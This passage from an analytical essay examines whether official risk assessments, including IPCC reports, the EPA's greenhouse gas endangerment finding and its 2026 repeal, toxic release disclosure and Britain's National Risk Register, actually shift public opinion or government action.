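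The findings on partisan media fit the theory of elite cues quite well. When the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh talked more about climate change, Republicans became less concerned and Democrats became more concerned. But other results are strange enough to suggest that there is too little data to divide this finely. More coverage on the main commercial television networks coincided with a large rise in Republican concern (0.74), while more coverage on PBS, the public broadcaster, coincided with a fall of the same size. Both effects could be real, but it seems more likely that the two kinds of coverage rose and fell together, so their effects could not be separated.

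Events did matter, mainly economic ones. Economic conditions and war deaths together accounted for about half of the variation in Republican concern, more than any of the media measures, and unemployment accounted for almost all of that. Democrats' concern rose when the economy grew. Hurricanes had no detectable effect on either party, and Republicans were less concerned in quarters of extreme weather. For Republicans at least, these results give more support to the claim that events move opinion than to the claim that politicians do.

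Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, studied scepticism about climate change rather than concern. They combined nearly 200 polls, some going back to 1986, and used software to track which politicians appeared in news coverage of climate change. They found that messages from Democrats had more to do with Republican voters' scepticism than messages from Republican leaders, whom many people assume to be responsible. When Democratic politicians called for climate action, Republican voters took this as a sign of what the other side believed and became more sceptical. An experiment with 3,000 Americans supported the idea that party cues can cause such a change. The participants were online volunteers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the whole country.

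This seems to contradict the finding by Brulle and colleagues that Democratic statements raised public concern. Both findings can be true, because the earlier study measured the whole public, and a rise among Democrats and independents could outweigh a fall among Republicans. Few people will hear of an official report unless someone prominent talks about it. But if those people all belong to one party, they may put off the other party's voters.

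Politicians can also decide what the public hears about a technical change. When the IPCC moved away from its most extreme warming scenario, Donald Trump announced that it had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", and conservative outlets took up the story. Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision* documents the episode. Media Matters campaigns against conservative media and is not a neutral source, but the episode is a clear example of an elite cue, because very few people would otherwise have heard that climate modellers had changed their scenarios.

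### The 2018 report on 1.5 °C

The best evidence that reports do move opinion concerns an unusually famous one, the IPCC's October 2018 special report on the effects of 1.5 °C of global warming and what it would take to stop there. Ogunbode, Doran and Böhm (2020), in *Exposure to the IPCC special report on 1.5 °C global warming*, surveyed a representative sample of Norwegians. Those who had come across the report saw climate change as more of a threat and were more concerned about it. The link was somewhat weaker among people on the right, and exposure was not linked to concern among those who placed themselves on the far right.

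Doran, Ogunbode and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to and learning from the IPCC special report*, found that Norwegians who had heard of the report were more likely to support climate protests, to plan on joining them, and to favour policies to cut emissions. The researchers also asked an open question about what people had learned. In the largest group of answers, people judged the report rather than stating a fact from it. Most often they said how serious the crisis was, while others doubted whether the information was credible.

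Worried people are more likely to notice climate news, so people who have heard of a climate report could be much more worried than those who haven't, even if the report changed nobody's mind. Suppose half the population is worried about the climate, and 60% of the worried hear of a report but only 30% of the others do. Of every 100 people, 45 have heard of the report, and 30 of those (67%) are worried. Of the 55 who haven't heard of it, 20 (36%) are worried. A researcher would find a gap of about 30 points, and the report would have caused none of it.

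The weaker link on the right has more than one possible explanation. The report may have persuaded everyone except people who distrust the IPCC. Or left-wing people may have come across it because they follow climate news, while people on the far right came across it because someone was making fun of it. The open-ended answers are slightly more helpful. If most people remember a verdict on the report and few remember a finding, they probably got much of what they know about it from someone else's commentary, which is roughly what the theory of elite cues would predict.

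*Communications* (2022), a book chapter on how the IPCC presents its work, describes how a paragraph from the report became the headline of a political campaign, which claimed that only 12 years remained to prevent dangerous climate change. Some Norwegians may have heard of the report because they already supported the climate protests, rather than supporting the protests because they had heard of the report. But without the report, the campaigners would have had no official source for their deadline.

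In an American poll, 47% of voters, including 68% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans, said that the 1.5 °C report had made them more concerned about climate change. As in Graham and Coppock's experiments, these answers may mostly reflect what people already thought. The 40-point gap between the parties is close to the 44-point gap in worry about warming that Gallup had found two years earlier, so the results might have looked much the same if the report had changed nobody's mind and voters had simply said whether they were concerned.

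Better evidence comes from polls that asked the same question before and after the next big IPCC report, in August 2021. The share of Americans who said they were very concerned about climate change was between 38% and 42% in earlier polls and 45% afterwards, a rise of 3 to 7 points. In polls of about 2,000 people, a 3-point rise would be barely distinguishable from sampling error, though a 7-point rise would be well outside it. The report also came out in a summer of severe heatwaves, fires and floods, any of which could have raised concern. It got a weaker response online than the 2018 report had, which makes it a little less likely that the report caused the rise.

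### What happens when researchers choose who gets the facts

Deryugina and Shurchkov ran an experiment with random assignment, which removes the problem of worried people seeking out the news. They tested figures on the scientific consensus rather than an IPCC report. One group saw exact figures, and another read a paragraph that said only that an "overwhelming majority" of scientists agreed. The second group's beliefs about warming hardly changed, so it seems to matter whether a summary gives a number.

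The experiment is a problem for the strongest version of the elite-cue view, in which partisans reject any information that doesn't suit their side. Belief that warming is already under way rose by 8 points among conservatives, 6 among liberals and 4 among moderates, and the differences between groups were within the margin of error. About two-thirds of the people who got the exact figures doubted that the figures represented all knowledgeable scientists, but seeing them still raised belief on average.

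Supporters of the elite-cue view can fairly reply that no politician took part in the experiment. People read a paragraph of facts in a survey, and nobody told them it was a hoax. In real life, people hear about a report and the reaction to it at about the same time, often in the same news story. The experiment shows that conservatives can accept the facts when they get them without the reaction, but they rarely get them that way outside a survey.

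The experiment's estimated effect on whether people thought policy could wait was close to zero, but the margin of error runs from nearly 5 points towards acting sooner to 3 points towards waiting. The information could therefore have changed policy views almost as much as it changed belief without the study detecting it.

### What the public gets to read

When people do hear about a climate assessment, they hear a version that others have rewritten. The IPCC's scientists write a long technical summary. Its lead authors and member governments then produce a much shorter Summary for Policymakers, and journalists mostly work from that. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) measured how the message changes between these stages. Using all six full assessments and coverage from ten large American and British news outlets, they matched claims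 in each text with the claims they came from. Large language models then scored all of the resulting pairs, about 114,000 in total.

The most important score was for severity. Pielke explains in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that it runs from −2 to +2. A positive score means that the later text puts more emphasis on the worse end of the earlier text's range. For example, the IPCC's latest assessment gives a range of 0.28 to 1.01 metres for sea level rise by 2100 across its scenarios. A newspaper that wrote only that the sea could rise by a metre would be within that range but would score above zero.

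Claims became more severe at both stages. Between the technical summary and the official summary, the average shift was 4% to 13% of the largest possible upward shift, depending on the assessment, and it was greatest in 2007. News coverage added another 5% to 9%. The largest possible shift is two steps on the scale, so 13% is about a quarter of a step, the same as if a quarter of the claims moved up one step and the rest stayed the same. The shift was in the same direction with each of three language models from three companies.

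These shifts are fairly small, and both the official summaries and the newspapers stayed within the ranges that the IPCC accepts. Most of the change came from quoting the higher numbers in a range. Less came from dropping words such as "likely", and almost none from picking the worst emissions scenarios. Pielke, a long-standing critic of the IPCC, calls this a bias and argues that the study understates the problem, because scientists had already relied too much on extreme scenarios before anyone wrote a summary. But a summary for people who have to prepare for bad outcomes might reasonably give those outcomes more space, and the scores show only that the emphasis changed, not whether it was misleading.

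Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets showed similar patterns. According to Pielke, they differed over the three previous assessments but were almost identical in the latest one, and Fox News changed the message least. On average, conservative outlets did not tone down the reports' claims, which is evidence against the idea that conservatives are less worried because their media hide the bad news. Conservative outlets may still cover the reports less often, or report the numbers accurately but surround them with people who dismiss them. Galiani and colleagues compared claims with their sources, which would not necessarily detect a host's scorn for the IPCC.

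It also weakens the explanation that the reports have had little effect because the public only gets a watered-down version. Newspaper readers have had a slightly stronger version than the scientists wrote. However, *Framing the climate crisis*, an automated analysis of responses to IPCC reports from 2013 to 2022, found only limited changes in the tone and content of news stories and environmental groups' statements, so someone who had read about the 2014 assessment may have found little in the coverage of the 2022 one to change their mind.

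### What would decide between the two readings

Assessments may persuade the people they reach but have a small national effect because they reach so few. Alternatively, concern may come from politics and the economy, and hearing about a report may mostly be a sign that someone was already concerned. Existing studies don't separate these explanations very well, but better studies could.

The easiest improvement would be to interview the same people before and after a report. The IPCC announces its publication dates well in advance, so pollsters have time to prepare. They could then see whether people who heard of the report became more concerned than they had been, not just whether they were more concerned than other people. Their concern should rise after publication if the first reading is right, and should have been just as high beforehand if the second is.

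People who notice a report may also be people whose concern was already growing, so a randomized experiment would be better still. Researchers could pick half of their respondents at random and pay them to read a news story about the report in the week it comes out, then question everyone a month later, after politicians have commented on it. This would test the effect of the facts when they compete with elite cues, which Deryugina and Shurchkov's experiment did not do. Each half would need as many people as each of two ordinary polls would need to detect the same 1.5-point difference. Interviewing everyone beforehand would cut that to about 6,000 in each half, provided people's answers are fairly stable (a correlation of 0.8).

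A third test would vary how politicians react to a report. Some participants would read only about the report, others would also read that a leader of their own party had endorsed it, and others that the leader had attacked it. The strong version of the elite-cue view predicts that the report will have little effect on its own and that the leader's reaction will have a large one. That version is wrong if the report still raises concern among people who have just read their own leader's attack on it.

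## The view that assessments act through law and institutions rather than opinion

An assessment can change policy without changing public opinion. Some laws require an official to act once a government body has found that something is dangerous. Others require an agency to study the likely harm before it builds a dam, or require a company to publish what it emits. People who think assessments work mainly in this way don't treat unchanged polls as evidence of failure. They look at whether officials, judges and firms did anything after the assessment came out that they wouldn't have done otherwise.

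Supporters of this view have a good example in climate change. Americans' worry about it fell sharply after 2007, but in May 2010 the federal government set its first limits on greenhouse gases from cars. It could do so because of an official finding that drew heavily on the IPCC's reports, which seem to have had little effect on public concern.

### Slow influence on officials

The American sociologist Carol Weiss argued in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) that even officials rarely base a decision directly on a study, as researchers hope they will. She thought research mostly influences them through what she called enlightenment, in which they pick up general ideas over many years from studies and from people who have read them, usually without remembering the source. These ideas affect which problems they notice and what they think could be done. When Weiss interviewed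 155 officials in mental health agencies, most thought that research had influenced their work, but few could name a decision that a particular study had settled.

An official who thinks of smoking as an addiction rather than a habit, for instance, will consider different policies, even if they have never read the Surgeon General's 1988 report. Almost any test would miss this influence, not just a count of citations. Slow influence can't be dated and leaves few documents behind, so someone who believes in it can explain away any failure to find an effect. It can also do harm. Weiss warned that wrong and outdated findings spread in the same way and could lead to "endarkenment".

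### The finding on greenhouse gases

An assessment's effect is much easier to trace when its findings trigger a legal duty. The best-known American example is in the Clean Air Act of 1970. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set emission standards for new vehicles if he or she judges that they contribute to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare.

Environmental groups asked EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, and EPA refused. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in Massachusetts v. EPA that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act. According to Mondaq's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation After EPA’s Repeal*, the agency then had to determine whether the gases endanger the public. If they did, it had to regulate them for new vehicles or give a valid scientific reason for not doing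 so. It could no longer decline just because it thought regulation was bad policy.

Even then, someone in government had to be willing to make the finding. In December 2007 EPA emailed a draft to George W. Bush's White House, where officials chose not to open the email. EPA made the finding two years later, under Barack Obama. It combined evidence from EPA's own experts, the National Academies and other scientists (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026, *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?*). It concluded that six greenhouse gases threaten the health and welfare of current and future generations, and that new vehicles add to them. The finding did not itself require anything of industry.

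After its 2009 endangerment finding, EPA set emission limits for cars in 2010 and for heavy vehicles in 2011. In 2015 it regulated power plants, and noted that it did not need a new endangerment finding. In 2016 it issued rules on methane from oil and gas wells, and a separate finding on aircraft that relied on the same body of evidence. Opponents challenged the 2009 finding in court and lost in 2012 and 2023.

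The finding seems to have set a minimum level of emissions regulation, though a low one. The first Trump administration is better evidence of this than the Obama administration, which wanted to regulate emissions and might have found some other way. The Trump administration didn't want to regulate them, and it replaced Obama's rules for cars and power plants with much weaker ones. But it left the finding in place and did not claim that it could do without rules altogether.

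The effect on emissions is harder to estimate. According to Tandon and colleagues, the research firm Rhodium Group projected that if EPA removed 31 regulatory policies, including the finding and the rules that depend on it, American emissions in 2035 would be 26–35% below their 2005 level. With the policies in place, they would be 32–44% below it. The difference of 6 to 9 percentage points is a lot of carbon dioxide, but most of the projected fall would happen either way because clean energy has become cheap.

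### The repeal

In 2025 the second Trump administration set out to repeal the finding itself. The Energy Department recruited five researchers known for rejecting mainstream climate science, called them the Climate Working Group, and published their critical review of the evidence in July. EPA cited the group's draft when it proposed the repeal, arguing among other things that the science was too uncertain to support the finding.

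The National Academies (2025) replied in September and paid for the work themselves. They concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate, that the evidence had since grown stronger, and that the harm to Americans' health and welfare was "beyond scientific dispute". Meanwhile, two environmental groups sued over how the Energy Department had set up its panel. According to Harvard EELP, the environmental and energy law programme at Harvard Law School, a federal court ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, open records and a fair balance of views.

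By the time EPA announced the repeal on 12 February 2026, it had dropped the scientific argument. In the published rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), EPA argues that the Clean Air Act covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and that only Congress can decide what to do about a global problem. It adds that eliminating all greenhouse gases from American vehicles would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them. In a footnote, it disclaims any new finding about climate science but also declines to endorse the old one. EPA also states that it did not rely on the Energy Department's report for any part of the decision, a passage that the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2026) reproduced and called good news.

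The National Academies may deserve some credit for that. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* describes their 135-page report as the most powerful of the submissions against the proposal, and suggests that EPA dropped the working group's report to avoid trouble in court. But an administration that wanted the repeal to last had good reason to prefer the legal argument even if the Academies had written nothing. A future administration could reverse a new scientific finding with another one. If the courts agree that EPA has no authority over greenhouse gases, however, future administrations won't be able to regulate them under the act, as Harvard EELP points out.

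The courts have not yet decided whether the repeal is lawful. Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on the day EPA published it, and 24 states followed in March. On 5 October 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the repeal while it considers the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). The repeal remains in force because the challengers did not meet the strict conditions for suspending it. The court also refused to wait for EPA to answer requests to reconsider the repeal, and gave the parties 30 days to propose how they would present their written arguments. The case was still pending in late November.

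EPA has already moved on to other sectors. On 14 September it repealed most of the Biden administration's greenhouse gas rules for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest. EPA (2026) projects that the completed repeal will save $310 billion.

The repeal could also hurt the companies it was supposed to help. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody could sue power companies over their greenhouse gases under federal common law, because Congress had given EPA the job of regulating them. Oil companies now make a related argument against the city of Boulder, Colorado, which is suing them under state law. The Justice Department supports them and argues that the Clean Air Act makes EPA the main regulator of these emissions. But EPA now denies having that role, as Chemnick (2026) points out in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*. The department can still argue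 that the Constitution reserves interstate and international matters for the federal government, but lawyers whom Chemnick interviewed think its case is weaker. More than 30 similar suits by states, tribes and local governments are pending, according to Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies’ Appeal* (2026).

Opponents worked hard to remove the endangerment finding because so many rules depended on it. When the Trump administration disagreed with the 2025 advisory on alcohol, it only had to leave cancer out of the next dietary guidelines. To remove the endangerment finding, it had to publish a proposal, take comments, answer them and defend the result in court. Legal force therefore gives opponents more reason to attack an assessment, but also makes the assessment harder to remove. Assessments without legal force can also be attacked. Congress closed its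 own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, although the office's reports were not binding.

The episode also gives reason to doubt that good science will protect an assessment. The National Academies could show that the 2009 finding was right about the climate, but the repeal depended on what Congress meant by "air pollution", which the Academies couldn't settle.

### Assessments that agencies write before they decide

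Most official assessments have less legal force than the endangerment finding. An agency has to write the assessment before it acts, but the assessment places few limits on what the agency then decides. American presidents have required regulatory impact assessments for major rules since 1981, and many other governments have similar requirements.

Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, reviewed the American evidence and found little sign that the analyses had substantially improved regulation. They partly blamed the quality of the analyses, many of which left out basic information such as the net benefits of the rule. Shapiro and Morrall (2012), in *The Triumph of Regulatory Politics*, similarly found that rules with more thorough analyses did not have noticeably higher net benefits. Net benefits were higher for rules that attracted few public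 comments and that agencies didn't rush out at the end of a presidency.

Some analyses clearly have changed rules. In 1987 EPA reviewed 15 of its own analyses, which had cost about $10 million in total, and credited them with improvements worth more than $10 billion. Most of that came from one decision to remove lead from petrol faster than planned. Morgenstern's *Economic Analyses at EPA* (1997) collected twelve case studies, many by people who had worked on the rules, and reported that the analysis had improved every rule to some extent. Both accounts probably favour the successes, because they come largely from people assessing their own work.

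People say at least as often that the analysis came too late. Carrigan and Shapiro (2017) argue in *What's Wrong with the Back of the Envelope?* that American agencies tend to produce their detailed analysis after choosing a policy, mainly to defend the choice. They recommend simpler analyses done much earlier. In *The Many Uses of Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Dunlop, Maggetti and colleagues (2012) studied British and European Union cases and distinguished assessments used to make a decision from those used for political purposes, to consult people, or to meet a formal requirement. The repeal of the endangerment finding is an extreme example. EPA prepared a regulatory impact assessment for the repeal, as a presidential order requires, and then stated in a footnote that none of its reasons for the repeal relied on the assessment.

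Nobody has a reliable figure for how often analyses change rules rather than only justify them. Researchers can read the final rule, but they rarely know what officials would have written without the analysis. They also can't see proposals that officials quietly dropped because the published numbers would have looked bad. Analyses can be worth doing even if they don't often change rules. In the 1990s a typical one cost somewhat more than half a million dollars, and a 1% saving on a rule that costs the economy $100 million a year would cover that within the first year.

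Environmental impact statements raise many of the same questions as risk assessments, except that opponents of a project can go to court over a bad one. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to write a statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so agencies do not have to choose the least harmful option.

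Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, nevertheless found that the requirement changed both agencies. They had to hire ecologists and other specialists to write the statements, and these specialists could argue for changes while a project was still being designed. Their colleagues listened because a weak statement could lose in court. If Taylor was right, most of the effect came before publication and depended on the threat of a lawsuit. That threat weakened in 2025, when the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies on what a statement has to cover. Delay also gives opponents some leverage, since statements in the 2010s took four and a half years on average, but opponents can use it to stop wind farms as easily as coal mines.

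### Publishing what factories release

Disclosure laws put pressure on firms without any official having to decide anything. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires American factories to report how many pounds of certain chemicals they release each year. The law set no limit on releases, but EPA publishes the figures by factory and by chemical. The figures aren't a full risk assessment, because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another.

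EPA published the first figures in June 1989. Hamilton (1995) found in *Pollution as News* that journalists were more likely to write about firms with larger releases. On the first day, listed companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value, relative to what the overall market's movement would have predicted. That is a small loss for a large company, but it shows that investors learned something new. Presumably they expected clean-up costs, lawsuits or tighter rules.

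Some firms seem to have responded. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most when the figures were published went on to cut their reported releases by more than others in their industries. Nationally, reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in about a decade.

How much of that was real is disputed, because factories report their own figures and often estimate them. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?*, traced some of the largest cuts to changes in what factories counted as a release. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from EPA's air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always show up in the air. The pattern of digits in the reports for lead and nitric acid also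 looked wrong, which suggests that some figures were guessed or falsified.

Reported releases can also fall without any dishonesty, because a factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount in a year. If its use drops slightly below that amount, it can stop reporting, and thousands of pounds of releases disappear from the inventory although little has changed. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same were true of the whole country, a real fall of more than a quarter would remain. Not all of that can be attributed to the inventory, because Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and EPA was also asking companies to make voluntary cuts. Still, this is better evidence of an effect on behaviour than exists for most official publications, and it doesn't depend on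 ordinary people having read anything.

### Who passes the law in the first place

Legislatures had to pass all of these laws, and legislators don't usually vote for such laws unless they already think the problem is serious. So perhaps the legal view still requires persuasion, but before the law passes. Congress became interested in the Toxics Release Inventory only after a disaster, and in 1985 the House of Representatives voted 212 to 211 to extend the reporting to chemicals that cause long-term harm such as cancer. In *Taxes, Torts, and the Toxics Release Inventory*, Hamilton (1997) tried to explain the House votes by members' ideology and the interests of their districts. The inventory's figures can't have persuaded anyone, because they did not exist yet. This looks much more like the view that politicians and events drive policy than like a separate third view.

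The reply is that a legislature has to be persuaded only once, and only in general terms. When Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, it was worried about smog and did not vote on carbon dioxide. In 2009 the House passed a climate bill by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. EPA still limited greenhouse gas emissions from cars in 2010, using the 1970 act. Triggers let an assessment have consequences even when no majority supports action, which people who rely on persuasion would not expect. I think this reply is right about the past, at least for greenhouse gases.

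This view may not hold for much longer. Critics have long objected to agencies using old laws to settle huge new questions, and *APHA v. EPA Amicus Brief* (2026), from Senator Cruz's office, defends EPA's repeal on the grounds that it preserves Congress's authority to make law. In 2022 the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a question of great economic and political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. EPA relies on both rulings in its repeal. If the courts agree with EPA, a law's general trigger for regulation will cover only the kinds of harm that legislators plainly had in mind. David Widawsky of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, told Tandon and colleagues that Congress could restore the duty to regulate most directly by declaring the gases harmful itself.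 That would require the majority that climate legislation lacked in 2009.

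## Whether the public notices: national risk registers

The three views differ first on whether the public needs to notice an assessment or only officials do. Britain's national risk register is a useful case because the government has published it since 2008 partly to make people more aware of danger. The government now runs a large annual survey of what people know about emergencies and how they prepare.

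### How Britain makes its register

The register starts as a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), one department takes charge of each risk, writes the reasonable worst-case scenario, and estimates its likelihood and impact. Panels of experts, each with an independent chair, then review the work. The published version omits some of the classified material. In the 2023 edition of the *National Risk Register*, ministers promised to withhold information only for a specific reason, such as national security or commercial confidentiality.

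The latest edition of the UK's National Risk Register came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 95 risks. The previous edition covered 89, according to the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* website. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines the likelihood scores, which range from 1 for a chance below 0.2% to 5 for a chance above 25%. The scores cover a five-year period, or two years for attacks, because attackers can change their plans quickly. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen gets the top score for impact and a 4 for likelihood, which means a 5 to 25% chance over five years, or roughly 1 to 6% a year.

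These numbers are easier to understand than the words used to describe them. The guide labels the 5 to 25% band "High". Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* calls a cyber attack on data centres, which falls in that band, "highly unlikely". Both labels are defensible, since a 10% chance is high for a catastrophe but still means it probably won't happen. Someone who saw only the words could think the attack either likely or very unlikely.

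AI first appeared in the register in 2023, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. The government treats it as a chronic risk, which does gradual and continuous damage, rather than a sudden emergency. It therefore has no place of its own on the register's grid of likelihood and impact. A companion document, the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), covers AI and 25 other chronic risks. Departments must also show how AI could make sudden emergencies worse, for example by automating cyber attacks. The government's list of new entries for 2026 includes attacks on water companies and data centres, large digital failures and interference in elections, but not the loss-of-control scenario that a member of Parliament had asked about in February.

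The first register, in 2008, was meant to make people more aware of the risks and encourage them to think about their own preparations. The current register is for planners, and households have a separate website, GOV.UK/Prepare. But Gwent Prepared's *UK 2026 National Risk Register Published* (2026), a notice from emergency planners in south-east Wales, still lists better awareness first among the register's purposes. It is therefore fair to ask whether the public has noticed the register, though it could be useful to planners even if the public hasn't.

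### What people know about emergencies

No study seems to isolate the register's effect on what the public believes. The best evidence is indirect. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) surveyed 10,791 adults online between February and May. Only 23% remembered seeing or hearing any advice in the past year on how to prepare for an emergency, 14% had ever visited GOV.UK/Prepare, and 13% thought their household was largely or totally prepared.

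In the same survey, 84% thought it important for the government to share its plans for large emergencies, and 54% felt uninformed about them. In an earlier survey of 2,000 adults by the Young Foundation, a research charity, 42% said they knew where to find effective crisis advice, according to Civil Service World's *Survey shows low public confidence in government’s crisis capabilities*. That is three times the share who had visited the government's site. Some may have had other sources in mind, but many people probably assume they could find the advice if they needed it and never look.

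None of this directly measures whether the public notices the register. The UK government's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness* (2026), the questionnaire behind the official figures, has no question on whether people have heard of the register. It covers 15 kinds of emergency, but AI is not one of them. Interviewing also finished two months before the 2026 edition of the register came out.

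The survey shows that wider publicity can have little effect on what people do. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults who remembered any advice rose from 19% to 23%, but the share of those who said they had acted on it fell from 63% to 56%. In each year, therefore, about one adult in eight said they had acted on advice. Perhaps the extra people who heard it were already less interested in emergencies.

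People's beliefs about particular dangers seem to have followed the news. The share who thought war likely to affect their local area within two years rose from 19% to 28%, the biggest change for any emergency. A new conflict in the Middle East is a much more plausible cause than anything in the register. For terrorism, the share rose from 20% to 25% after an attack on a synagogue in Manchester in October 2025. But the share expecting a damaging storm fell from 55% to 51%, even though three storms caused severe disruption in January 2026.

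### Asking people to read a ranking

The low figures might mean that people would ignore a register even if they saw it, or only that they don't see it. Rocks, Schubert and colleagues (2017), in *Engaging with Comparative Risk Appraisals*, came closer to testing the first possibility. In 2012 they recruited people in England through a marketing company, which paid them in shopping points, and got usable answers from 2,065. The survey covered 12 risks that the environment department was managing, including floods, foot and mouth disease, genetically modified organisms, and nanomaterials (engineered materials with extremely small particles). Over about half an hour, participants read a short description of each risk and then rated its impact on the environment, the economy and society, with all 12 in view so they could compare and adjust their ratings.

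Participants assessed 12 risks that officials and technical specialists had already assessed. Their assessments differed from the experts' when they considered the risks one at a time, but their ranking was similar when they considered all 12 together. They then saw the expert assessment and expressed moderate confidence in it.

This is only weak evidence in favour of risk registers. Rocks and colleagues say they could compare the public and expert assessments only subjectively, because of how they had collected the experts' views. They also give no figure for participants' confidence in the experts. The public's combined scores ran from 4.1 for coastal erosion to 5.0 for floods on a seven-point scale, so the order of many risks depended on differences of a tenth of a point. Participants were also better educated than the population, with 41% holding degrees compared with 31% of people in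 England.

The study also can't show that an expert ranking changes minds. Participants saw the experts' ranking after they had given their own ratings, and Rocks and colleagues report no second round of ratings. If people who compare risks side by side already rank them much as experts do, the experts' ranking may not change their views much. The exceptions were two technologies, genetically modified organisms and nanomaterials. Participants thought these would do more serious harm than the experts did, perhaps because they were unfamiliar. If participants had believed an expert assessment of those two risks, they would have been less worried about them.

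### The pandemic entry

The government failed to prepare properly for a pandemic even though its own register had ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks since the first edition, so public inattention can't explain the failure. The 2017 edition estimated that an influenza pandemic could cause between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths. It had a separate entry for other new infectious diseases, which it estimated could cause up to 100 deaths.

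COVID-19 belonged under the second entry but caused deaths on the scale of the first. Opening a debate in the House of Lords (2023), Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired a committee on extreme risks, said officials had told the committee that other governments regarded the British assessment as a gold standard. By then about 211,000 people had died. The register was wrong about which diseases could cause a catastrophic pandemic, though it had correctly recognised that one could occur.

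The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Ministers had not ignored the ranking, but their pandemic strategy dated from 2011, concerned influenza, and included too little on stopping a disease from spreading. By June 2020 the government had acted fully on eight of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus, an October 2016 rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the work, and the ministerial committee responsible for such threats had not met since early 2017. The Inquiry also criticised ministers for not challenging the advice they received, and their advisers for giving them too narrow a range of opinion.

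Parliament responded even less to the ranking. After Cygnus, officials drafted a bill with emergency powers for an influenza pandemic, but ministers did not introduce it. Members did not vote on such powers until March 2020, when they passed the Coronavirus Act within a week of its introduction. Publishing the ranking for twelve years had not led to a law, although the draft saved time once the government needed one.

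This is mixed evidence for the view that assessments act through institutions. The ranking led to a strategy, an exercise and a draft bill, and the country might have had none of them without it, but it did not oblige ministers to finish any of this work. It also did some harm, because planners who relied on the influenza scenario prepared for the wrong disease. More public interest would not obviously have helped, since anyone who read about new infectious diseases in the register would have expected up to 100 deaths.

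The bigger changes came after the pandemic. The UK government set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience, brought more outside experts into the risk assessment, and began a review of national resilience in direct response to the Inquiry's report. It has since held its largest ever pandemic exercise. According to the Cabinet Office, its pandemic planning now allows for all five routes by which a disease can spread. We would expect this sequence if events drive policy. The Inquiry still seems to have affected what the government did, but it was reporting to ministers who had just lived through a pandemic.

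### A brochure through every door

In 2018 Sweden's Civil Contingencies Agency posted a brochure, If Crisis or War Comes, to all 4.8 million households, so people didn't have to look for the advice. In November 2024 it began posting a longer edition to more than five million. The brochure explains how to store food and water, what the warning sirens mean and where to find shelter. It is closer to an official warning than to a risk assessment, because it mostly gives instructions and doesn't score the dangers.

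Posting a brochure gets it to people, but some will throw it away unread. Its effect on those who read it is also hard to measure. The agency can survey people about whether they remember the brochure and whether they have stored water, but it sent the brochure to everyone, so there is no comparison group of households that didn't get it. Russia invaded Ukraine between the two editions, and Sweden joined NATO a few months before the second, so many Swedes would probably have bought extra water and tinned food even without the brochure.

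Two official British surveys allow a similar, though unplanned, comparison between sending people a message and leaving them to find it. In September 2025, between the surveys, the government sent a test alert to mobile phones across the country. The share of adults who knew about the emergency alert service rose from 63% to 74%, while the share who had visited GOV.UK/Prepare rose from 13% to 14%. The test and its publicity probably explain most of the 11-point rise. The government also sent real alerts in January 2026, but only to about half a million people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. The rise in awareness is good evidence that the government can get nearly everyone's attention for a moment. However, knowing that the service exists is much easier than understanding a risk, and the share of households that felt well prepared did not change.

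A randomised trial could show how much of the problem is that the register doesn't reach people. The British government has started a multi-year campaign called Be Ready. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* mentions the campaign in its November 2026 summary, which also calls the government complacent. Officials could randomly assign the country's postcodes to three groups. Households in the first would get a leaflet of practical advice, those in the second would get the same leaflet with the register's main risks and scores added, and those in the third would get nothing for the first year. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the assessment adds anything to the advice.

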